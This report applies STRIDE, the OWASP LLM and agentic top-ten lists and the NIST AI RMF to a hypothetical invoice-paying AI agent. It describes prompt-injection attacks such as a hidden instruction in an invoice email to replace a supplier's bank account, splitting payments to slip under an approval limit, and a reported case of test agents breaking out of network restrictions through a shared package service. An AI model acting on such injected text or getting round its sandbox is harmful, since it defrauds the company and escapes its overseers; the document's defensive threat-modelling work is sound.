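# Applying STRIDE, the OWASP LLM risks and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to one enterprise AI agent

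## What the three frameworks are and what each one examines

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets the model call tools and take several steps towards a goal. Companies now give agents office work that employees used to do, such as reading mail, searching databases, changing records and moving money. Before a company deploys an agent, somebody has to work out what could go wrong and what to do about it, mostly using methods they already have. Three of the best known are STRIDE, Microsoft's scheme for finding threats in software designs; the "top ten" lists from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project; and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

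An assessor uses STRIDE to examine a design, the OWASP lists to check an application for known weaknesses, and the AI RMF to examine an organisation and how it handles an AI system. A careful assessment with one framework can therefore miss whole classes of problems. To show which ones, this report applies all three to the same hypothetical invoice agent, which reads emails from suppliers, looks up contracts, updates supplier records and schedules payments. All figures for the agent are illustrative.

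### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A language model turns text into more text. In a plain chatbot, a person reads the new text and decides whether to do anything. In an agent, software checks the model's output for a request to use a tool. If the output contains a request for a supplier's contract, the software fetches the contract, adds it to the context window (all the text the model reads at one step) and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps, and nobody has to read anything in between. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security vendor Invicti, quotes the OWASP list on the consequence: "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action".

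Agents also differ from chat interfaces in their use of memory. Many agents store notes and read them back in later tasks, so a false bank detail stored in March can still affect a payment in June. Agents also need permissions to use tools. When the invoice agent changes a supplier record, it uses either an employee's account or one the company set up for it, and the database applies that account's rights regardless of what text led to the request. According to Invicti, a model that can send emails and change files with its user's privileges lets an attacker do far more than a chat interface does.

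The distinction between chatbots and agents is less clear now that many chatbots search the web and remember their users. For an assessor, the label matters less than how much the software can do, and with whose access rights, before a person checks its work.

### STRIDE

STRIDE began at Microsoft. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) presented it on 1 April 1999 as a model that the company's Security Task Force wanted every product team to adopt, including those for Windows, Office and Exchange. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (acting in a way that nobody can later prove), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

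The article appeared in an internal journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade. In Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, Adam Shostack nevertheless calls it revolutionary, because Kohnfelder and Garg were the first to structure the search for threats. They wanted product teams to find the problems in their own products, whereas Shostack's own paper from those years, a security analysis of smart cards written with Bruce Schneier, gave readers the conclusions of experts.

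Under Kohnfelder and Garg's method, teams were to examine the design first to find threats, then look for vulnerabilities in the implementation, and then close the gaps. A team can take the first step before it has written any code. Analysts today usually work from a data flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them, though the 1999 article does not mention one. No organization issues editions of STRIDE, so there is no current version to look up. The six headings have hardly changed, except that the original "repudiability" is now "repudiation".

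Near the end of their 1999 article, Kohnfelder and Garg list some threats that software alone cannot deal with and that also need policies and procedures. One is "privilege misuse", in which somebody with administrator rights browses an untrusted website or edits a document from an untrusted source. An invoice agent that can schedule payments and spends its day reading emails from outside the company does something very similar, but as part of its job rather than out of bad habit.

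### The two OWASP lists

OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose original top ten list covers web applications. Its GenAI Security Project keeps a similar list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), first published in 2023 according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The current edition, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, dates from 3 August 2026. OWASP (2026) addresses it to developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. Cyber Security News names Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros as the project's leads.

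At the top of the list stands prompt injection: text that a model reads and follows as an instruction against the wishes of the system's owner. Sensitive information disclosure comes second and excessive agency third, which means that an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. After these come

- supply chain (flaws in models, data or software from outside);
- data and model poisoning;
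- unbounded consumption (running up computing costs);
- misinformation;
- hidden context exposure (leaks of instructions and other text that users should not see);
- vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index through which a model finds documents);
- improper output handling, where a program uses a model's output without checking it.

Older guides call the last of these "insecure output handling". Both names refer to the same entry and still appear together, for instance in Bugcrowd's *OWASP top 10 security threats facing AI systems*.

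The OWASP list lets an assessor compare an application, whether existing or in development, with weaknesses that other people have already met. Invicti reports that for the 2026 edition the project collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and combined them with a vote among practitioners. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams defend hard against it, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would look much the same if the attack were simply rarer than practitioners fear. Either way, a risk's place on the list mostly reflects experienced people's judgement about applications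 in general and doesn't estimate the risk to a particular invoice agent.

A separate list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, came out in December 2025, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Its full title also includes the year 2026, so it is easy to confuse with the newer LLM list. OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. In the same announcement, Lambros explained that one list was no longer enough because earlier work on LLM security dealt with single interactions with a model, while agents "plan, persist, and delegate across tools and systems".

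The boundary in the 2026 LLM list is similar. According to Invicti's summary, the LLM list applies where the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies where the model is an actor with tools, memory and downstream effects. The invoice agent fits both descriptions, because its model reads and classifies invoices and the agent then pays them. OWASP advises using both lists in such cases.

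The new edition also has an appendix that links its ten entries to nine other frameworks, including the agentic list and the AI RMF but not STRIDE. So anyone who wants to connect an OWASP finding to a threat in a design diagram has to do it by hand.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST, an agency that writes standards and guidance, released version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST says more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. The framework describes itself as voluntary and is intended for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. These include both the vendor of an invoice agent and the company that buys it.

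NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) defines an AI system broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" that, for given objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, with varying levels of autonomy. This covers the invoice agent, but it would also cover a spam filter. Most of the framework concerns the people around the system. It has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists results that an organisation should reach under each. For example, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems and has a procedure for retiring them safely. A diagram of the software would not show any of this. Users of the framework may choose the parts that suit them, and NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". The framework also leaves room to decide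 whether to build or deploy the system at all, which STRIDE and the OWASP lists largely take as settled.

Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No public draft of the revision seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The change could complicate cross-referencing, because OWASP also has an entry called "misinformation", which covers false or unsupported model output that a person or program relies on. A company will have to manage that problem whatever the revised framework calls it. The Generative AI Profile, a companion document of July 2024, adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

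As Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)". The order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), keeps the legal definition the same and exempts old rules, contracts and grants. Documents from before the order keep their wording, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, so the AI Risk Management Framework keeps its name.

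NIST's closest material on agents is recent and unfinished, so readers who search its site for guidance will need the new term. The overlays project will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system, and NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of them. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) also published a draft classification of attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", open for comment until 18 December. Both treat security more narrowly than the AI RMF does.

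### Threat, weakness, risk and control

The three frameworks use the same terms with slightly different meanings. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as "any potential occurrence, malicious or otherwise" that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. This includes accidents, although most of their examples involve an intruder. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes a threat possible, and an attack is an action an intruder takes to exploit it.

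OWASP calls all ten of its entries "risks", but under the 1999 definitions they are of different kinds. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a weakness, and misinformation is closer to a threat, since it can occur without an attacker. This does little harm if the assessor notices it, but someone who copies the ten names into a table of risks will count causes and effects as separate problems.

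The AI RMF asks organisations to document the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", whether helpful or harmful, and lets them use numbers, verbal ratings or a mixture. Kohnfelder and Garg offer no such scale, but they concede that a team may reasonably leave some denial-of-service threats alone if it identifies them and gives its reasons. This is close to what a risk manager would call accepting a risk.

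"Control" has the widest range of meanings. NIST uses it for policies and procedures as well as technical measures, including those that only detect a problem or help the organisation recover from one. OWASP usually says "mitigation", and Kohnfelder and Garg write of measures that close security gaps.

An example from the invoice agent illustrates definitions of the four words that work in all three frameworks. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier writes to the company and gives a new bank account.

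- The *threat* is that the company pays the fraudster.
- One *weakness* is that the agent can change a supplier's account number on the strength of an email alone.
- The *risk* is that threat together with a judgement of how likely it is and how much the company would lose.
- A *control* is any measure that makes the loss less likely or smaller. The company could, for instance, put a tool gateway between the agent and its tools, meaning ordinary software that checks each call before it runs, and have it hold every payment to a changed account until a clerk has telephoned the supplier.

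An analyst using STRIDE would probably start with the threat in this case and classify it as spoofing. A reviewer using the OWASP LLM risks would start with the weakness, and a risk manager using the AI RMF would ask who in the company had accepted the risk.

| Framework | Object | User | Output | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | The design of a system | Product teams and security analysts | Threats under six headings | During design, and again when the design changes |
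| OWASP LLM and agentic lists | An application, compared with known weaknesses | Developers, architects and security teams | Weaknesses found, with mitigations for each | During building and review, and again with each new edition |
| AI RMF | An organisation's handling of an AI system | Executives, risk managers and the teams that build, buy or run the system | Policies, responsibilities, test results and decisions about risks | Throughout the life of the system |

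## Drawing the example agent: components, data flows and trust boundaries

The company in the example receives 1,200 supplier invoices a month. Of these, 600 are for up to €1,000, 400 are for €1,000 to €5,000, and 200 are larger. Five of the 1,200 are hostile, meaning somebody wrote them to get money or information out of the company. These figures are illustrative, and five a month may be far too many or too few for a real company.

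Besides handling invoices, the agent takes requests from clerks in the accounts department, for example to find out why a payment is late.

### Parts and flows

Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft article on STRIDE, draw outside parties as rectangles, processes as circles, data stores as pairs of parallel lines and data flows as arrows. The invoice agent has two outside parties, the supplier and the accounts clerk, and four processes:

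- The *controller* runs the agent's loop. It collects text, sends it to the model and passes on any tool call in the reply.
- The *hosted model* runs on a provider's servers.
- The *tool gateway* checks tool calls and carries them out.
- The *web dashboard* shows clerks what the agent has done and lets them approve payments.

There are also four stores. The document index holds contracts in searchable form, and the memory holds notes the agent keeps between tasks. The finance system holds the payment schedule and the supplier records, including their bank details. The fourth is the log.

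Drawing the hosted model as a process on the far side of a trust boundary means checking it for all six STRIDE threats. Hernan and colleagues check processes for all six, but external entities only for spoofing and repudiation. The choice is debatable because Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* counts anything outside one's direct control as an external entity and gives third-party APIs as an example, which would make the model a rectangle.

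Twelve flows connect the parts.

| No. | Flow | What it carries | Boundary crossed in the first drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier to controller | Emails and invoices | Suppliers and company |
| 2 | Clerk to controller | Requests, through the company's internal chat | None |
| 3 | Controller and model | The context window; the model's replies | Company and model provider |
| 4 | Controller and document index | Searches; passages from contracts | None |
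| 5 | Controller and memory | Old and new notes | None |
| 6 | Controller and gateway | Tool calls and their results | None |
| 7 | Gateway and finance system | Supplier records, changes to them, payments | Agent and finance system |
| 8 | Gateway to outgoing email | Messages to suppliers | Suppliers and company |
| 9 | Controller to dashboard | Summaries; payments awaiting approval | None |
| 10 | Dashboard and clerk | Web pages; the clerk's clicks | Dashboard and clerk's browser |
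| 11 | Dashboard to gateway | Approvals | None |
| 12 | Gateway to log | A record of each tool call | None |

According to Microsoft's *Threat modeling once again*, a trust boundary, drawn as a dotted line, occurs where one component doesn't trust the one on the other side. Hernan and colleagues call these lines perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. The four boundaries in the table are fairly safe choices. Anyone can write to the company's invoice address. The model provider receives company data and returns text that the company did not produce. A mistake behind the third boundary costs money. The clerk's browser runs on a machine that may have other web pages open or malicious software installed.

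Flow 2 crosses no boundary, because clerks log in to the chat with their company accounts. Microsoft, however, classes every user message as untrusted in the guidance for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. This caution can be useful even with employees, because clerks will sometimes paste a supplier's text into a request.

One of the rules Hernan and colleagues give for checking a drawing is that every store needs a reader and a writer. This drawing breaks that rule twice. Nobody reads the invoice agent's log, as was true of a database in their own sample system, and no arrow shows how contracts get into the document index. A note under the diagram should explain that a nightly job copies signed contracts from the company's archive into the index, and that nobody is assigned to read the log.

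### The first design

The three assessments start from a version of the agent with four deliberate flaws.

- The gateway uses one service account, which can read all supplier records.
- The agent may change suppliers' bank details.
- Payments of up to €5,000 need no approval. Clerks therefore approve 200 invoices a month, and the other 1,000 go through without anyone looking at them.
- The log contains only tool calls. After a wrong payment, an investigator could see that the agent had changed an account number but not which text had led it to do so.

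The gateway checks that each call has the right form and holds any payment above €5,000 until an approval arrives. It has no other rules. A team in a hurry could easily build something like this, because a single account is quickest to set up and a €5,000 limit saves the clerks most of the work.

### The boundary missing from the drawing

In flow 3, each time the controller calls the model, it sends a single text made up of the company's instructions, the clerk's request if there is one, the supplier's email, passages from contracts, notes from memory and the results of earlier tool calls. Because only some of this text was written by the company, an analyst would want a trust boundary between that part and the rest, and it would have to run through the middle of the context window.

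Databases have a boundary of this kind. If a web form passes a customer's name to a database through a parameterised query, the database engine treats the name as data even if it contains a valid command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, with no separate channel for instructions.

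Developers label each message with a role, such as "system", "user" or "tool", and train models to obey some roles and treat others only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models' internal activity reflects these labels. They put identical passages under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. They then labelled real users' messages as tool output. In four models, the classifier still rated this text as 76 to 88% likely to be a user's, so the way a passage sounded outweighed its label. The confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the success rate was 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most.

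The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at keeping roles apart. Most of the models Ye and colleagues tested also ignored nearly all ordinary injected commands. Training therefore helps, but Ye and colleagues attribute this to models recognising familiar attacks, which does little against an attacker who keeps rephrasing.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no defence can be perfect in a model that processes instructions and data in one shared representation without enforced separation. The proof doesn't cover models built differently, and it gives little indication of how often attacks succeed in practice. For the drawing, it is enough that no currently known mechanism inside the model reliably separates instructions from data.

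Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave the invoice agent exposed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can mislead an agent even if it follows no outside instructions. For example, a fraudster could put their own account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice. The agent also can't ignore every outside instruction, because some are reasonable, such as a supplier's request that the company quote an order number on the transfer.

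### Ways to draw the problem

One option is to draw a trust boundary through the context window. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) has a "context boundary" between trusted instructions and content that arrives while the agent is running. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, marks a similar boundary in the text by wrapping outside content in tags. This shows where prompt injection happens, but readers of a data flow diagram will expect some software to check what crosses a trust boundary, and here only the model could do it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering but says they do not create a hard security boundary.

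The step just before the model, where the prompt is assembled, is a better place to look for a trust boundary. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes prompt assembly as a "first-class security boundary". The invoice agent's controller assembles prompts with ordinary code, so the company can decide which emails and notes go in and record where each came from. An assessor can show this step in a second diagram that covers only the controller.

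Other analysts draw more trust boundaries. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) has seven, including one between memory and future sessions, and the TROOPERS conference slides *Every Component Passed Review* (2026) put one at every hand-off between zones such as inputs, tools and memory. A boundary at the memory is worth considering because a note that the agent saves from a hostile email will later look like the company's own. But if nearly all twelve arrows cross a boundary, the drawing no longer shows a reader where to look first.

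Treating the model's output as untrusted, whatever the input, suits the invoice agent best. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) recommended treating language models as potential attackers when designing a system. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025) turned this into an exercise in which the assessor replaces every model in the design with an attacker and sees what changes. In the first design, an attacker in the model's place could read every supplier record, redirect any supplier's payments and schedule transfers of up to €5,000 without approval. The result is the same whether the bad output comes from an injected instruction, a misread invoice or a fault in the model's training, so the assessor can decide where to put the checks without first settling how likely each cause is.

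Papers differ on how much of the model to distrust. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and the system prompt among the components that security depends on, and treats only the output as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the whole model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a program it runs. The second view is more realistic for the invoice agent, because a company that rents its model can't inspect the weights. Both views require checking the output before anything acts on it.

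In the first version of the drawing, the boundary between the agent and the finance system crosses flow 7, behind the gateway. If the gateway is to check the model's output, the boundary has to move in front of it. The gateway, the log and the finance system are then on the trusted side, and the controller, index, memory and dashboard are on the other. Flow 6, which carries the tool calls, now crosses the boundary. So does flow 11, because the dashboard displays what the controller sends, and a clerk who reads a misleading summary may approve the wrong payment. Flow 7 no longer crosses it, and there are still four boundaries.

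The new line only helps if there is no way around the gateway. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tests restricted direct network connections, but the agents could use a shared software-package service that made internet requests on their behalf. A diagram showing only direct connections would have missed that route. For the invoice agent, an assessor should check whether the mail server, or any other service that the controller shares with the rest of the company, offers a similar route around the gateway. The gateway's rules matter just as much, because as long as they allow the agent to change bank details, a fraudulent change in the right form will pass.

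A stricter method labels the data on every flow. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, each piece of data is labelled trusted or untrusted, anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted, and a policy engine outside the model checks the labels before each tool call. The labels would show the mix of trusted and untrusted data in flow 3, which is drawn as a single arrow. The method is awkward for invoices, though, because nearly every task begins with a supplier's email. Nearly everything the model produces would be labelled untrusted, and a rule against paying on untrusted data would stop all 1,200 payments. The company would need exceptions, such as for payments whose amount and account number match records that the supplier can't edit.

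For a first assessment, four boundaries and a note on flow 3 listing the sources of the text are probably enough. No fixed drawing will capture everything, because the model's behaviour determines at run time which boundaries the agent crosses (Leath and Huang, 2026, *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*).

### Whose permissions the agent uses

The arrow from the gateway to the finance system doesn't show whose account the gateway uses to log in. In the first design it is a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose a clerk who deals only with cleaning firms asks the agent what the company pays its lawyers. The finance system wouldn't show the clerk that record, but it shows it to the service account, and the agent passes the answer on to the clerk. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own greater rights on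 behalf of someone who lacks them. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, recommends checking whether the user behind a request has permission for the action. It also warns that service accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session. In the invoice agent's log, every action would appear under the same name, regardless of who asked for it.

The alternative is to give the agent the user's own permissions. Brauchler suggests that the software either attach the user's authorisation to each tool call or send every operation through the user's session. The authorisation mechanism should stay out of the context window, where injected text could interfere with it. With either method, the finance system rejects the query about the lawyers, so the company doesn't have to rely on the model to withhold the answer.

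Delegation works less well for the agent's main job. Most invoices arrive by email with no clerk involved, so the gateway has no user whose permissions it could use. It could use the permissions of the clerk responsible for the supplier, but then that clerk's name would appear on payments the clerk had never seen. Delegated rights can also be too broad. If a clerk is allowed to change bank details, an attacker can exploit that right through a malicious email that the agent reads while working for the clerk.

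David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. A supplier is allowed to send invoices and ask about its own payments, so an agent that has just read a supplier's email could prepare a payment but couldn't release it or change the bank details.

A sensible redesign would use both kinds of account. The agent would handle a clerk's requests with that clerk's permissions, and process invoices from the mailbox under a narrow service account that can read the relevant supplier's record and propose a payment. The company would have more accounts to maintain, and it would first have to make sure that the clerks' permissions are correct. Many companies have never checked them carefully because a clerk with too much access rarely looks through hundreds of supplier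 records, but an agent with the same access can do so in minutes.

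## Running STRIDE over the diagram

Microsoft's first threat-modelling teams took each part of a diagram and asked what the spoofing threat was, then the tampering threat, and so on through all six STRIDE categories. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* recounts that they dropped this method as too improvised once they noticed that some threats make sense only for some kinds of part. The resulting procedure is called STRIDE-per-element.

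- For outside parties, the analyst asks about spoofing and repudiation. Somebody can pose as a supplier, and a supplier can deny having sent an email. The other four threats make little sense for something that may be a human being.
- For processes, the analyst asks about all six.
- For data stores, the questions are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A store only holds data, so it has no privileges for anyone to elevate. If the store is a log, the analyst adds repudiation, because someone who wants to deny an action may delete the entries or bury them under thousands of others.
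- For data flows, the analyst asks whether someone could change, read or block what is moving, which gives the same three threats as for stores.

In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack traces this scheme to an unpublished analysis of known security flaws by his colleagues Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard. He makes "no claim of universal applicability" for it. The scheme concentrates on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

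The invoice agent has 2 outside parties, 4 processes, 4 stores and 12 flows. This gives 77 questions: 2 × 2 + 4 × 6 + 4 × 3 + 12 × 3, plus one for repudiation at the log. The table sorts them by threat and lists the security property each threat violates, according to a chart Shostack used for training at Microsoft.

| Threat | Property it violates | Asked of | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Outside parties, processes | 6 |
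| Tampering | Integrity | Processes, stores, flows | 20 |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Outside parties, processes, the log | 7 |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Processes, stores, flows | 20 |
| Denial of service | Availability | Processes, stores, flows | 20 |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Processes | 4 |

Only four questions concern elevation of privilege, although an agent with a powerful service account is an obvious place to look for it. The number of questions about each threat depends on the elements in the diagram, which has more arrows than anything else, and does not indicate how important the threat is. It also depends on how the analyst classifies each element. If the hosted model were drawn as an outside party, the total would be 73, and none of the questions would cover whether the model's provider could leak the company's data.

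### Cutting the list

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) found that student teams needed 33 minutes on average to identify one correct threat. At that pace, with one threat per question, analyzing the invoice agent would take about 42 hours.

The analyst first drops the flows that cross no trust boundary. Once the boundary in front of the finance system has moved to the near side of the gateway, these are flows 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 12. Dropping them removes 18 questions and leaves 59. Little is lost, because the analyst still examines the parts at both ends of each flow. For example, the analyst no longer asks about tampering with data on its way to the memory, but still asks about tampering with the memory itself.

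The students also used a technique called reduction, from Microsoft's handbook. If two elements of the same type face the same threats, the analyst examines one and applies the result to both. Flows 1, 3, 8 and 10 share the threat that someone between the two ends reads, changes or blocks the traffic. Flows 6 and 11 both carry requests to the gateway. Treating each group as one flow reduces the six flows to two and leaves 47 questions.

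Ten of these 47 are about denial of service. For an accounts department, those ten can be reduced to two, which leaves 39 in total: what happens if any part of the system stops working for a few days, and what happens if somebody deliberately overloads it. The team can answer many of the 39 in one line by citing the company's ordinary IT measures, such as backups and staff logins, and spend its time on the rest.

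In another variant, STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst examines each flow together with the parts it connects. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared this variant with STRIDE-per-element, and according to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the teams working per interaction did better. The per-interaction variant might suit agents, since most threats arise where text or requests pass from one part to another. The example uses the per-element variant because it is easier to count and to check for gaps.

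### Six findings for the invoice agent

A usable finding includes the element, the threat, the consequence and a control. Shostack prefers changing the design, then using a standard measure such as an access list, then inventing a special measure (with caution), and finally accepting the risk. The six findings below concern the agent's first design, with its four deliberate flaws.

The spoofing finding is about the web dashboard. The gateway holds every payment above €5,000 until an approval arrives, but it doesn't check where the approval comes from. The model can't forge one, because the controller passes on only tool calls. But any other program that can reach the gateway over the company's network could pose as the dashboard and release a payment of €80,000, bypassing the clerks' check on the 200 largest invoices a month. To prevent this, the dashboard should attach proof of the clerk's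 login to each approval, along with the amount and the account number, and the gateway should verify all three.

Tampering affects the document index, where the agent looks up prices. A nightly job fills the index from the company's contract archive. Suppose an employee colluding with a cleaning firm replaces the firm's contract in the archive with a copy that raises the hourly rate from €40 to €46. The next invoice, for 100 hours, comes to €4,600 instead of €4,000. The agent compares it with the altered contract, finds that they match and pays without approval, and will do so every month. The job should copy only files that match a fingerprint taken when both parties signed, and it should report any contract that has changed.

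The worst gap in the first design falls under repudiation. The log records the agent's tool calls but not the text that led to them. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's account number and then pays €4,800 into the new account. The supplier and the clerk who deals with that supplier both deny asking for the change. Without the text, nobody can tell whether the change came from a fraudulent email, a passage that a clerk pasted into the chat, an old note in the memory or a misreading by the model. The company can't settle the dispute or find out which other payments the same cause has affected.

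Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context as well as actions, and its *Threat modeling AI* makes their traceability a measure of success. For the invoice agent, the controller should save the full context window at every step under a number that also appears in the log entry for the tool call. It should also record the model version and the person who made the request, if there was one. The saved text has to go to a store where the controller can add entries but not change them. Because the log will now contain bank details and contract terms, the analyst has to ask the disclosure question again for the log, and somebody has to read it.

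Even a complete log would show only what the model had read before it acted, not why it acted. Asking the model for its reasons afterwards would not reliably supply them. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), a guide to threats in the parts of a system that use language models, warns that a model will make up a plausible answer and that a second run may not produce the same output.

Information disclosure can happen through outgoing email, flow 8. For example, a supplier asks by email which rate applies to weekend work. The agent searches the index, retrieves a passage from a competitor's contract along with the right one, and quotes both, revealing the competitor's prices to the supplier. A standard measure is to restrict each search to the contracts of the supplier whose email the agent is processing. The controller can enforce this in ordinary code before any results reach the model.

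The agent is most exposed to denial of service through its public invoice address. An attacker could send 20,000 emails with long attachments, and the agent would pass all of them to the hosted model. The company would pay for the processing while 1,200 real invoices waited. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review that applies STRIDE to several typical deployments, gives this kind of attack a higher severity score when attackers need no privileges, and anyone can email this address. A daily spending cap would protect the budget but make the blockage worse, because an attacker could use up the cap by ten in the morning. Limits for each sender, applied before emails reach the model, are better, and the clerks also need a way to pay urgent invoices by hand.

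The gateway allows elevation of privilege because it checks each payment separately against the €5,000 limit. An invoice for €9,600 needs a clerk's approval, but the agent can avoid this by splitting it into two payments of €4,800. An attacker who can influence the agent can therefore move any sum in instalments, which is more authority than the company meant to give the agent. The gateway should apply the limit to each invoice as a whole and to the total it pays a supplier within, say, 30 days. Clerks would then also have to review some honest suppliers' weekly invoices, so the company may prefer to set the 30-day limit separately for each contract.

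### Where to file prompt injection

Prompt injection could contribute to several of the six findings, although none of them is named after it. For example, one of the five hostile emails that arrive each month looks like an invoice from a cleaning firm but contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for the agent to replace the firm's account number before paying. Analysts can file this attack under at least three STRIDE categories.

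If the attack is classed as tampering, the problem is that outside text has corrupted the agent's instructions. The matching control is to protect the prompt by having the controller strip out hidden text, filter suspicious phrases and mark outside content. The usual defences against tampering, such as digital signatures on messages, don't help, because the email arrived exactly as the fraudster wrote it.

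Under spoofing, the text falsely appears to be an order from someone entitled to give one. Experiments by Ye and colleagues support this reading, since the models they tested identified the speaker largely by a passage's style. The control is authentication. The agent can still change bank details, but the gateway requires proof that a logged-in clerk asked for the change.

Under elevation of privilege, the problem is that a stranger who is only allowed to send invoices has edited a supplier record. The company responds by reducing what the agent can do, for instance by using the narrow service account for supplier mail, which can't change bank details no matter who appears to be asking.

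If the fraudster leaves out the hidden line and prints a different account number on the invoice, a filter has no instruction to catch and the gateway has no order to authenticate. Of the three kinds of control, only a restriction on the agent's powers still works, in this case a rule that it may pay only into accounts already on record. Elevation of privilege is therefore the most useful heading for the invoice agent, with the other two sets of controls as extra layers.

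Published analyses classify threats differently. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, treat injection as a way around a model's safety training and classify it as elevation of privilege. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies STRIDE to a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. It places most threats under tampering and information disclosure, and lists prompt injection among the most common attacks. It also places unpredictable model behaviour under denial of service, which would lead a reader to add spare capacity rather than check the model's output.

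Whether the choice of letter matters depends on what the letters are for. In Microsoft's account of STRIDE-per-element, analysts categorize threats to help them find mitigations. Shostack designed his newer list as a set of prompts for thinking and warns that a particular threat may not fit any category. A working rule compatible with both views is to record prompt injection once, under the letter whose control the company will rely on most, and mention the other letters in the text, because three separate entries would make one attack look like three.

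### Changing or adding letters

In response to such difficulties, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep STRIDE's six categories but redefine each for AI systems. Spoofing means impersonating a trusted model, tampering means poisoning data or models, and repudiation means losing any record of where an output came from. Information disclosure means recovering training data through repeated queries, denial of service means exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege means bypassing safety training.

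Some of these translations are helpful. The new meaning of repudiation, for example, helps find the gap in the invoice agent's log. Others are too narrow. A company that rents its model gains little from asking about fake models under spoofing if it stops asking about fake suppliers, and a question about safety training would miss the split payments at the gateway, which are unrelated to it.

The evidence for the method is one sandbox test of a chatbot built on Llama 3 8B, a small model. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried 50 hostile prompts three times each. Attacks succeeded in 80% of cases at first and in 15% after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and wrapped outside text in tags. (The percentages look rounded, since 15% of the 30 trials in one category would be 4.5.) They classed the attack as elevation of privilege, but neither defence reduced the chatbot's privileges.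 An attack counted as successful if the chatbot left its assigned role, revealed its instructions or produced forbidden content, so the test shows little about an agent that moves money. The test also didn't compare the new letters with the old ones. Any tester who knew about prompt injection could have tried the same prompts and added the same tags.

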